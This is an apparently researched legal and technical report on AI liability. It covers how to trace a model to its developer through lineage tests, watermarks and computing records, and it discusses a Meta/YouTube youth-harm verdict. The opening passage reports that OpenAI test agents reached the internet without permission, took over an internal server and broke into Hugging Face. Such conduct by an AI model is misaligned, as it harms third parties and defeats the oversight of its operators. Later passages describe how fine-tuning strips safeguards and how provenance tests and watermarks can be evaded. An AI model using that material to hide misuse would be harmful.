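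An ordinary negligence claim does not require intent, and OpenAI's technical report contains many of the facts needed for one. In May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led staff to the hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and they shut it down. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that ended at Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

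The but-for test looks easy to meet here, because the break-ins could not have happened if the agents had not been running. OpenAI's best defence is that it had dealt with the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then found a new one. But a jury might well decide that, after six weeks of warnings, a careful company would have paused the tests for more than two days.

Damages could be harder to recover, because California courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's losses appear to be mostly staff time and rebuilt systems. OpenAI could also ask for lower damages because the agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. In Anthropic's case, a court would have to divide fault between Anthropic and Irregular, because they misunderstood each other about how the tests were set up.

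Hugging Face had not sued by early October, and no settlement was public. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to release the agents' full records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. ThreatCluster's *Alabama AG Investigates OpenAI Over Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach.

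On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that was not involved in the break-in, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that much of the complaint comes from OpenAI's report and METR's. LASST is seeking a court order against further intrusions but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

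LASST relies on a California statute, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute helps LASST attribute the act to OpenAI, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Knowledge of earlier escapes would not prove that OpenAI knew agents were inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI maintains that its security leaders had not understood what the early signs meant.

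LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. This argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in 2023, in a medical association's suit against an insurer. Hugging Face would have found it much easier to show a loss.

### The same attack with an open-weight model

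If someone had downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and used it to attack Hugging Face from rented computers, Hugging Face's own logs might have looked much the same. But no developer would have received an alert, found the stolen credentials and called to ask about them.

The investigation would then have started with the person who rented the computers and opened the storage account. An American claimant can often sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the hosting companies for customer records. If those records led to a stolen credit card, there might be nobody to sue. To find the developer, investigators would need recovered logs showing which model was used, or enough of its output to test statistically which model produced it.

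A developer identified in this way would have no record of the attack and could not have stopped it. It would argue that a stranger's crime broke the chain of causation, and that the attacker could have used a competitor's model instead. The second argument resembles the claim that other producers would have sold the oil if Chevron had not. Its strength depends on whether another freely available model could have done the same damage. Investigators could test this by giving several such models the same task in a sealed copy of the victim's systems.

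## Tracing an unlabelled model to its developer

If police seize an attacker's computer with the model still on it, they can compare the file with the ones developers have published, and an exact match identifies the model. This won't work if the attacker has altered the file, or if there is no file to seize because the model runs on the servers of a company that won't say where the model came from. A lineage test, which is meant for both situations, checks statistically whether one model descends from another. Most versions need only the suspect model's answers to chosen prompts.

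Researchers design these tests mainly for developers who think another company has built on their model in breach of its licence. Such a developer wants to prove the connection and will readily supply its own records. In an injury case, the claimant wants to prove the connection, and the developer may prefer to withhold its records.

### Agreement on the next word

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes the simplest test. The tester starts with up to a few thousand unfinished sentences that have no obvious ending, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". The suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models each supply the next token, which is a word or part of one. The tester declares a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than with any control, by a margin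 too large to put down to chance.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible parent on 52 percent of 3,000 sentences and with the closest control on 45 percent. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in ten million tries. But two models can also agree because their developers trained them on similar text.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models. One collection had 10 well-known base models and 100 fine-tuned descendants (models trained further on a smaller set of examples), with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The other had 531 smaller models. Using 3,000 sentences, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. When the tester already suspected one particular parent, almost every match was correct.

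Testing with more sentences identified more real descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test also picked up models that were only similar. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10 percent of the matches in the second collection were correct. A model that writes computer code resembles other coding models more than it resembles a general chatbot, so a tester who uses only chatbots as controls will mistake unrelated coding models for its parents.

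In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a false match when they applied the test to two models that the research group EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models agreed on 80 percent of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77 percent. The prompts came from the training text, which probably made the test harder to pass than newly written sentences would have. A claimant would still have identified the right developer, because EleutherAI made both models. The mistake would be more serious if two companies had trained on the same public text.

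### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids that problem. Developers usually shuffle their training text into a random order, and a finished model tends to assign slightly higher probability to passages from late in training than to early ones. The test takes its name from the palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing still shows faintly under the new.

The tester takes a sample of the original developer's training passages and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Some passages are predictable for any model, so the tester subtracts the score an unrelated reference model gives the same passage. The tester then checks whether the adjusted scores rise with a passage's position in the training order. Because that order was random, there is no real correlation if the suspect has no connection with the training run, and the tester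 can calculate the exact chance of a false match. Two companies that used identical text would have shuffled it differently, so the shared text would not produce a false match.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different dataset than its documentation stated. The correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test requires many passages. Even so, they estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $180 at 2025 prices.

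A claimant would need to know the training order, which only the developer knows. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to publish its training data could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A developer facing a damages claim has little reason to volunteer even that, so the claimant would probably need a court order, and the developer would need to have kept the records.

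Sometimes the victim has only the text that a model produced, such as a phishing email. One version of the test looks for phrases in the text that also occur in the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. In the experiments, 640,000 tokens of text were too few to show anything, and with 1.28 million, chance would produce the typical result 2.5 percent of the time. Another version needs far less text, but the developer must repeat the end of training on reshuffled data and check whether the text fits the original model better than the copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, chance would produce the typical result 0.14 percent of the time, but in a quarter of the trials the figure was 6 percent or more. In smaller experiments, moderate fine-tuning was enough to hide the connection. A 300-word email is therefore poor evidence of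 which model wrote it.

### Shared wrong answers

A teacher who suspects copying looks at the wrong answers, since two good students will share most of the right ones. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply the same idea to models in *Stemma*. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model and keep those on which it chooses the same wrong option even when the options are reordered. They drop questions on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake, and select the best 40 of the rest. The suspect model then answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the original's mistakes.

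In one comparison, a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose the same option as its parent model on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen 3 model matched the parent on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. The tester needs the parent model's internal probabilities to choose the questions, and anyone can obtain these if the model is open-weight. The tester needs only text output from the model being traced.

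Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models from seven lineages, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, comparing 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. The method detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a threshold that falsely matched no more than 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The detection rate rose to 93.5 percent in a second trial, where the researchers gave the suspect models hidden instructions, roles to play or retrieved documents. That is encouraging for tracing commercial products, which usually add all three to a model.

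On the original 770 pairs, Model Provenance Testing detected only 19.4 percent of the related ones at the same false positive rate. Much of the difference came from formatting, because the testers gave base models plain text but gave most suspects text with the markers that chat software adds. With plain text throughout, the older test detected 81.6 percent and Stemma detected 89.8 percent. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the older test, because Zhang and colleagues used the raw agreement rate and left out the control models that Nikolić and colleagues rely on.

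Stemma treats every model in a lineage as a relative, whether parent, sibling or cousin. A match can therefore lead a claimant to the company that trained the base model, but it does not show which of perhaps hundreds of people later altered that model.

### What alterations do to the evidence

| Alteration | Model Provenance Testing | Training-order test | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually detects the parent; heavy retraining can hide it | Very strong result in all but six of more than 40 cases | Detects most relatives; no separate rate |
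| Merging (combining the weights of several models) | No separate result | Still works on averages of models with the same base | One merged model in each lineage; no separate rate |
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | No result for finding the stronger model | Unlikely to find the stronger model, whose training text the new one never received | Finds the base model and does not look for the stronger one |
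| Deliberate disguise | Untested; noise in the answers could lower agreement | Three models largely escaped, at a heavy cost in quality | Untested; retraining on the public questions could defeat it |

Even a lineage test that works perfectly can miss the source of a harm if the model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes a model by the French company Mistral that someone later trained on answers from a model by China's DeepSeek. Stemma counts it as a relative of Mistral's other models. If the DeepSeek answers taught it to give dangerous medical advice, a claimant who relied on the lineage test would sue Mistral. To show that DeepSeek's answers made the difference, an expert could train two copies of the Mistral model, one with those answers and one without, and compare their advice. The expert would need to know which answers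 the trainer had used to run this but-for test of the training data.

None of the researchers tested their method against someone trying hard to defeat it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could alter a model's behaviour on their public question set, and suggest using private questions. The training-order test looks hardest to evade, because its designers assumed that the other side would know how it worked. The three fine-tuned models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which an attacker who wants a capable model would want to avoid.

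### Watermarks and content credentials

Tracing a model would be easier if every output named its developer. A text watermark comes close by slightly changing how the model chooses words. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the software favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key might find that 130 of 200 words come from the favoured halves, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. Content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, name the tool that made it, but they are lost if someone copies the text into a new document or takes a screenshot.

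Labels and watermarks work only if the person running the model leaves them in place. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that a company selling access to a model can label outputs on its own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the labelling software. Developers can build a watermark into the weights themselves, but users can remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model. The framework adds that developers of open-weight models cannot monitor how people use them or trace misuse back to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI releases such models itself.

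### The dispute over Solar Open

In January 2026 the South Korean company Upstage had to publicly defend its claim that it had trained its model Solar Open 100B from scratch. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, had published an analysis suggesting that Upstage had fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model by Z.AI (then better known as Zhipu AI). The accusation was awkward because South Korea was promoting home-grown AI.

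Both models were open-weight, so Ko could compare their parameters directly. He compared their LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals passing through a model, using cosine similarity. This measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum score of 1. KoreaTechDesk reports a similarity of 96.8 percent, while Sionic AI's code repository gives 0.99. Either figure would mean that the two models' LayerNorm weights point in nearly the same direction.

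A high cosine similarity means much less when all the numbers are positive and close together. If two unrelated lists have entries that average 1 and typically vary by 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²), or 0.99, because the shared average outweighs the differences. Subtracting the average from every entry lowers the similarity to roughly zero. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* accepts this point and explains that LayerNorm weights in many language models stay positive and tightly grouped, so a score of 0.99 means little until someone has calculated the score for other pairs of models. Nikolić and colleagues use control models for the same reason.

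Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion. Digital Today reports that on 2 January he presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, while some 2,000 watched online. Kim said that a developer training from scratch may borrow design ideas or code style from another model but may not reuse its weights.

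Checkpoints are better evidence than a similarity score because a model trained from scratch produces gibberish at first and improves slowly, whereas one that starts from GLM's weights can write fluently at once. Upstage had good reason to publish its records because they supported its case, but a developer whose records pointed to its own model as the source of an injury would have reason to withhold them. The training-order test could have provided independent evidence, but only Z.AI had the training order it requires.

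### Five hundred possible parents

Ko suspected one model, but an investigator holding a model of unknown origin may have to check hundreds. Suppose there are 500 candidates, one of which is the true parent, and a test that detects the true parent 90 percent of the time and wrongly matches 1 percent of the others. On average, it will produce 0.9 correct matches and about 5 false ones (1 percent of 499). The chance that a match is right is therefore 0.9 ÷ 5.9, or about 15 percent. An expert who told the jury that the test was wrong only 1 percent of the time would badly mislead them, even though the figure is accurate.

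A civil claimant must show a probability above 50 percent. With 500 candidates, that requires a false positive rate below about 0.18 percent. Measuring a rate that low takes far more data than anyone has collected. A test that accurate would make only about one mistake on Zhang and colleagues' 672 unrelated pairs, so a single extra mistake would double the estimated rate.

Other evidence helps more than a slightly better test. If files recovered from the attacker's machine narrow the list to five models, a match on the same test is right about 96 percent of the time. If the evidence already gives one candidate an even chance of being the parent, a match raises the probability to 99 percent. A second lineage test could also help. If its errors were independent of the first test's, a candidate that matched on both would be the true parent about 94 percent of the time. The real figure is probably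 lower, because a model that falsely matches on one test because it was trained on similar text may well do so on the other.

Nikolić and colleagues handle long lists differently, by naming only the closest candidate, and only if it is clearly closer than the rest. This keeps false matches from piling up, but they tested it with at most 57 base models, and a longer list will contain more near-identical candidates. The training-order test could easily handle 500 candidates, or even thousands, because its error rate is one in 100 million, but every developer on the list would have to hand over its records. No method can find a parent model that isn't on the list, such as one stolen before its developer released it.

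### What a judge would make of the tests

Lineage tests do well on the first two *Daubert* factors, testing and peer review. Anyone can rerun them on public models, and Nikolić and colleagues published theirs at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

These tests' error rates are known only for particular conditions. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for the 1 percent rate on the same 672 pairs they used to measure it, so a new set of models could give a higher rate. The largest model in any of the three studies had 14 billion parameters, while Solar Open has about 100 billion. Performance also fell to 19.4 percent in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which suggests how much it can change when a tester formats the questions differently. Since Rule 702 also covers how an expert applied the method, a careful expert would run the test again on models of known origin that resemble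 the suspect model in size, language and purpose, and report that error rate.

Standards and general acceptance are weaker points. Nobody has fixed which controls to use or how much agreement is enough, and the methods are still changing. A new one, *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, makes small changes to each question and checks whether the two models' answers shift in the same way. It reports better results than earlier methods of the same type on a shared set of test models. While the best method changes every few months, it will be hard to satisfy California's rule that specialists must generally accept a new technique.

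Opposing lawyers will also quote Zhang and colleagues, who warn against using Stemma scores as the sole basis for attribution and recommend reading them alongside licences, development records and other technical evidence. A judge could reasonably let an expert testify that a suspect model shares far more mistakes with the defendant's model than unrelated models do, but not that the test proves where the suspect model came from.

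If a developer is as likely as not to be the source before testing, and a test with Stemma's published rates finds no match, there is still about an 11 percent chance that the developer is the source. The negative result would probably be enough to defeat the claim, but it falls well short of proving that the developer was not involved.

### What computing records can show

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, which leaves records of its own. Cloud companies keep accounts of who rented which chips and for how long. A register of advanced chips would add who owns the rest. A standard approximation for the number of operations in a training run is

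operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 52,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 52 days. Suppose a company says it trained such a model from scratch, but its accounts show that it used 100 chips for five days. That is about 1 percent of the computing required, so the company either had other computers or started from somebody else's model.

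Such records are much less useful for finding a person who altered a model. Nikolić and colleagues note that customizing a model takes orders of magnitude less computing than training one. A job that small is easy to miss among a company's other work, and someone who customizes a model at home on their own chips may leave no outside record. Even a complete bill does not show what the chips were used for, because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next.

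Proving what happened in a training run requires records made during it. A developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals, log the data used between them, and give an outsider a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint as it is saved. This makes it difficult to invent a history afterwards. An inspector can later pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The inspector needs access to the data and enough chips to repeat the work, and must allow for small rounding differences between machines, which a forger could exploit to some extent. If Upstage had followed this procedure, an outsider could have verified its checkpoints without relying on a company presentation.

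### The one-third rule

European regulators already use the amount of computing to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties, such as keeping technical documentation, then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

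If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than 10²⁴ to modify it. Few will ever come near that. Even before the guidelines appeared, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reported that the EU's AI Office expected the provider rules to cover very few modifiers. The rule sensibly spares thousands of small firms from paperwork. But it does not determine who caused an injury, and a court that used it to decide that would excuse those responsible for some of the most dangerous modifications.

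### Why computing is a poor measure of harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever releases it, but an operation on a chip can make a model more dangerous, make it safer or do neither. Computing is therefore not AI's equivalent of carbon, even though both are measured in standard units and leave commercial records, and a few large companies account for most of the total.

Williams and colleagues describe how modifiers can increase the risk from a model by improving its capabilities or undoing its safety features. They cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose.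 Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that refuses most requests to write fraudulent emails. Someone else uses 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, 0.001 percent as many, to remove the refusals. The original model helps with 10 of every 100 attempted frauds, and the altered one helps with 90. If $1 million in damages were divided in proportion to the computing each party used, the modifier would owe about $10.

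The Shapley value, which Quilcaille and colleagues approximated for fossil fuel companies, gives a very different answer. The developer's work allows 10 frauds by itself and adds 90 when combined with the modifier's, so its average contribution is 50. The modifier's work allows none by itself and adds 80 to the developer's, so its average is 40. The developer's share is therefore 56 percent and the modifier's 44. A jury would probably give the modifier a larger share for removing the safeguards on purpose. These shares depend on an estimate of what the original model would have done, which a computing bill doesn't provide but an expert can obtain by testing both versions on the same requests.

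Modifiers can also do damage unintentionally. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safeguards. The firm that built the clinic's triage assistant might have adapted an open-weight model to medical vocabulary and, without noticing, made it less likely to flag an emergency. Conversely, a flaw in a popular base model can spread to thousands of products whose makers changed nothing relevant. Most of the responsibility then belongs with the original developer, however much computing the others used.

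Extra computing can reduce harm. If two developers train equally capable models and one then uses another 10 percent of computing on safety training, dividing liability in proportion to computing would make the more careful company pay more. Market share liability also divides damages unfairly when products are not equally dangerous, but a measure based on computing would be worse because it would penalize precautions.

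The best argument for using computing is that it is objective and roughly tracks a model's capability, which limits the damage the model can do. A legislature could reasonably use it to set each developer's contribution to a compensation fund, much as New York tried to charge oil companies by the tonne. That would be a policy decision that large developers should pay, and victims would not have to prove which model was involved.

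## The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Juries can divide responsibility without a unit like the tonne of carbon. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Instagram, and 30 percent to Google's YouTube. The claimant is 20 and appears in court papers as K.G.M.; her lawyers called her Kaley.

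Kaley sued in 2023, saying that compulsive use of the platforms since early childhood had contributed to her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. She started using YouTube at six. She joined Instagram at nine, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), or at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). *K.G.M. v. Meta* was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth, about 2,000 of which were pending.

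Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors therefore had to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw and consider only how the companies had designed and run their platforms. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters.

### Evidence that feeds can harm teenagers

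The claimants in the coordinated Los Angeles cases wanted to call 11 experts on general causation. Judge Carolyn Kuhl admitted 10 of them in *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). Most had reviewed published research. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, relied on four kinds of study.

| Kind of study | Twenge's reading of the results | What remains uncertain |
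|---|---|---|
| Trends over time | Teenage depression and loneliness rose suddenly in the early 2010s, as social media spread | Other things changed in those years, though Twenge thinks none fits the data nearly as well |
| Correlations | Teenagers who spend more hours on social media are more likely to be depressed, especially girls | Depressed teenagers may simply spend more time online |
| Studies that follow the same people | Social media use comes first and depression later | Trouble at home could lead to both |
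| Experiments | People assigned at random to cut back for two weeks or more became less lonely and depressed | They gave up the content along with the design |

Several experts also used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that help epidemiologists decide whether an association is causal. They include how strong and consistent the association is, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm.

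The companies had plenty of material for cross-examination. In 2024 the National Academies had concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist who testified in a deposition to "causal links" between social media and depression, had co-written a 2025 article that called the associations between social media and well-being inconclusive. Another study had found a correlation of only −0.056 between hours on social media and well-being, so hours accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in well-being between teenagers. Social media could still seriously harm a minority of teenagers even if the average association is that small, and several of the claimants' experts argued that some teenagers are far more vulnerable than others.

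Kuhl left these conflicts to the jury. Under *Sargon*, the California case on expert testimony, a judge checks whether an expert's reasoning is sound, not whether the conclusion is right. She also relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a state appeal court held that experts may infer causation from a body of research even if no single study has reached the same conclusion.

Separating the effects of the design from those of the content was harder. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot admitted she could not name a study that showed two groups the same posts with different features. Kuhl answered that many studies had found harm regardless of what teenagers viewed, which suggested that the design was responsible. That inference is weak, because a study that counts hours without recording what people watched cannot separate the two effects. But Kuhl was deciding only whether the jury could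 hear the experts, and she noted that claimants did not have to show that content had done no harm.

The companies also complained that the experts had lumped all the platforms together. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, replied that health officials warn about cigarettes without testing every brand, and that the platforms had copied one another's most effective features. Kuhl accepted that experts on general causation could treat the platforms as a group. The companies could still argue at trial that this evidence did not prove a case against any one of them.

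Kuhl also limited what the experts could say. They could discuss the companies' internal documents but could not give opinions on what the companies intended or should have known. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer, could explain how features encourage excessive use but could not say whether such use causes mental illness. Kuhl excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Rubaek had not reviewed the research thoroughly, and Kuhl saw no reliable method connecting Rubaek's clinical experience to the effects of particular features.

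### The doubling-of-risk test

Research on thousands of teenagers can show that heavy use causes depression in some of them without showing whether it did so in Kaley. Some courts use a rule of thumb to infer the cause in an individual case. If exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, a randomly chosen exposed person who develops it probably did so because of the exposure.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 light users become depressed. The relative risk is the rate among heavy users divided by that rate.

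| Relative risk | Cases per 1,000 heavy users | Extra cases | Share of cases due to heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67 percent |

The last column is the fraction of attributable risk, or 1 − 1/relative risk. A claimant needs this fraction to be more than 50 percent, so the relative risk must be greater than 2.

Christakis cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent users of social media were 35 percent more likely than others to report persistent sadness, 21 percent more likely to have seriously considered suicide and 16 percent more likely to have planned it. Even if social media caused the whole difference, it would account for only 26, 17 and 14 percent of the cases among frequent users. A claimant with no other evidence would lose under the doubling rule.

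Courts that apply the rule derive it from the burden of proof. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges applied California law and said the claimants had to show that a morning sickness drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects. They accepted that a weaker result might be enough when combined with other evidence about the individual. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar threshold in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), however, New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to treat a relative risk of 2 as a minimum. The expert had relied on a figure of 1.55 for asbestos and colon cancer and had ruled out other risk factors in the patient.

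One reason for the disagreement is that the study's figure applies to the average patient, and individuals differ from the average. A teenager with a happy home and no family history of depression has fewer competing explanations for their depression, so the figure may understate the probability in that case. It may be too high for a teenager with many other troubles.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has raised the more technical objection that counting extra cases misses people who would have fallen ill anyway but were made ill sooner by the exposure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would become depressed by age 20 regardless, and heavy use adds no cases but brings these on three years early. By 20, there are 100 cases per 1,000 among both heavy users and other teenagers, so the relative risk is 1, even though heavy use harmed all 100 depressed heavy users.

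The rule also has odd effects on companies. If a product raises a risk by 90 percent, it causes 47 percent of the cases among its users, but its maker never pays. If it raises the risk by 110 percent, the maker pays in every case, although 48 percent of those cases would have happened anyway.

Kuhl applied no doubling threshold when she admitted the experts, and *Garner* would have made one difficult to impose at that stage. The expert in *Garner* estimated that diesel exhaust had given a railway worker an extra cancer risk of 0.29 to 0.39 percent. About 2 percent of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the worker's cancer, so even if every extra case had been lymphoma, the relative risk would have been below 1.25. The appeal court still held that the expert could testify that the exhaust had probably been a cause.

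The test also works better for a disease that people either have or do not have than for Kaley's claim, which was partly that social media had made existing problems worse. A study that only counts cases cannot measure such worsening.

### Trouble at home

Meta mainly argued that Kaley's difficulties had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and the company told jurors that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had used it less as she grew older. By its figures, she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short vertical videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began in 2020.

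Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she constantly compared herself with others. Her lawyers showed the jury a 35-foot collage of her selfies, many altered with beauty filters. They also produced a Meta memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although users were supposed to be at least 13.

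That memo is better evidence about what Meta knew than about Kaley's illness. The therapists' silence is a serious gap in her case, but a therapist who is treating a child for the effects of abuse may never ask about autoplay. The two explanations can also both be true, and the substantial factor test allows for both causes. An unhappy child may be more likely to turn to a phone and more vulnerable to what happens there.

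It was also unclear how much of this link an expert had to prove. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the companies argued that only experts can identify the medical cause of an injury. Kuhl asked how the law could distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). She had noted in the September ruling that juries may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. This makes psychological claims easier to prove than cancer claims, but the outcome then depends more on jurors' impressions of the witnesses.

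The Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of other causes, including sexual assault, from the next coordinated cases. Claimants in such cases can therefore expect the defence to examine traumatic events from their childhood in open court.

### The jury's answers

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. It answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. The first two were whether YouTube had been negligent in its design or operation, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.

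The other five concerned the failure to warn. The jury found that YouTube knew or should have known that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realize this. It also found that YouTube had not warned them adequately, that a reasonable company would have, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm.

The question put to the jurors combined general and specific causation in the words "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." They did not have to choose a diagnosis, name the feature responsible or decide whether Kaley was addicted. A yes answer therefore shows that the jury blamed YouTube's conduct, but gives little indication of which part of the scientific evidence persuaded it.

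The jury reached the same conclusions about Meta on negligence and failure to warn. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and Huamani and Ortutay report that two consistently dissented. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. After finding that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, it added $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportions. This brought Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million.

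### Seventy and thirty

Neither YouTube's form nor the press accounts of the verdict give a reason for the split. The jurors had heard that Kaley spent very little time on Shorts, which may have helped YouTube. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the jurors did not find Meta's chief executive credible, which may have hurt Meta. But an executive's credibility has little to do with how much of a user's depression the product caused. The jurors split the punitive damages the same way, which suggests that they formed one overall view of blame and used it for both splits.

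To calculate the shares instead, an expert would need to know how Kaley would have fared with each platform alone and with neither. Suppose she would score 10 points on a scale of symptoms with neither platform, because of her home life, 14 with YouTube alone, 22 with Instagram alone and 30 with both. Instagram adds 12 points on its own and 16 on top of YouTube, an average of 14. YouTube adds 4 on its own and 8 on top of Instagram, an average of 6. These averages, called Shapley values, split the 20 points added by the platforms 70 to 30 between Instagram and YouTube. The split leaves out the 10 points from her home life, which neither company caused.

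Only the last of the four scores can be observed. The other three also depend on what would have replaced the missing platform, since a girl without Instagram might have spent the same hours on TikTok. The jury's percentages are a judgement about this kind of evidence, and nobody can check them the way Pielke checked the climate study.

TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, were also defendants, but they settled before the trial on undisclosed terms. The percentages for Meta and YouTube add up to 100, so the jury assigned no share of the fault to TikTok or Snap. In principle it could have, because California juries may assign fault to companies that have settled. In October 2025 Kuhl also refused to strike the companies' apportionment defences, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025).

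If the jurors had assigned 20 percent to TikTok and Snap together and kept the same ratio between Meta and YouTube, Meta's share would have been 56 percent and YouTube's 24 percent. Each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so Meta would have paid $1.68 million of a $3 million award and YouTube $720,000. To get such a reduction, a defendant normally has to prove that the absent company was at fault. But arguing that TikTok's feed had harmed Kaley would have made it harder for Meta and YouTube to deny that their own feeds could have harmed her too.

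### Motions, appeals and the federal cases

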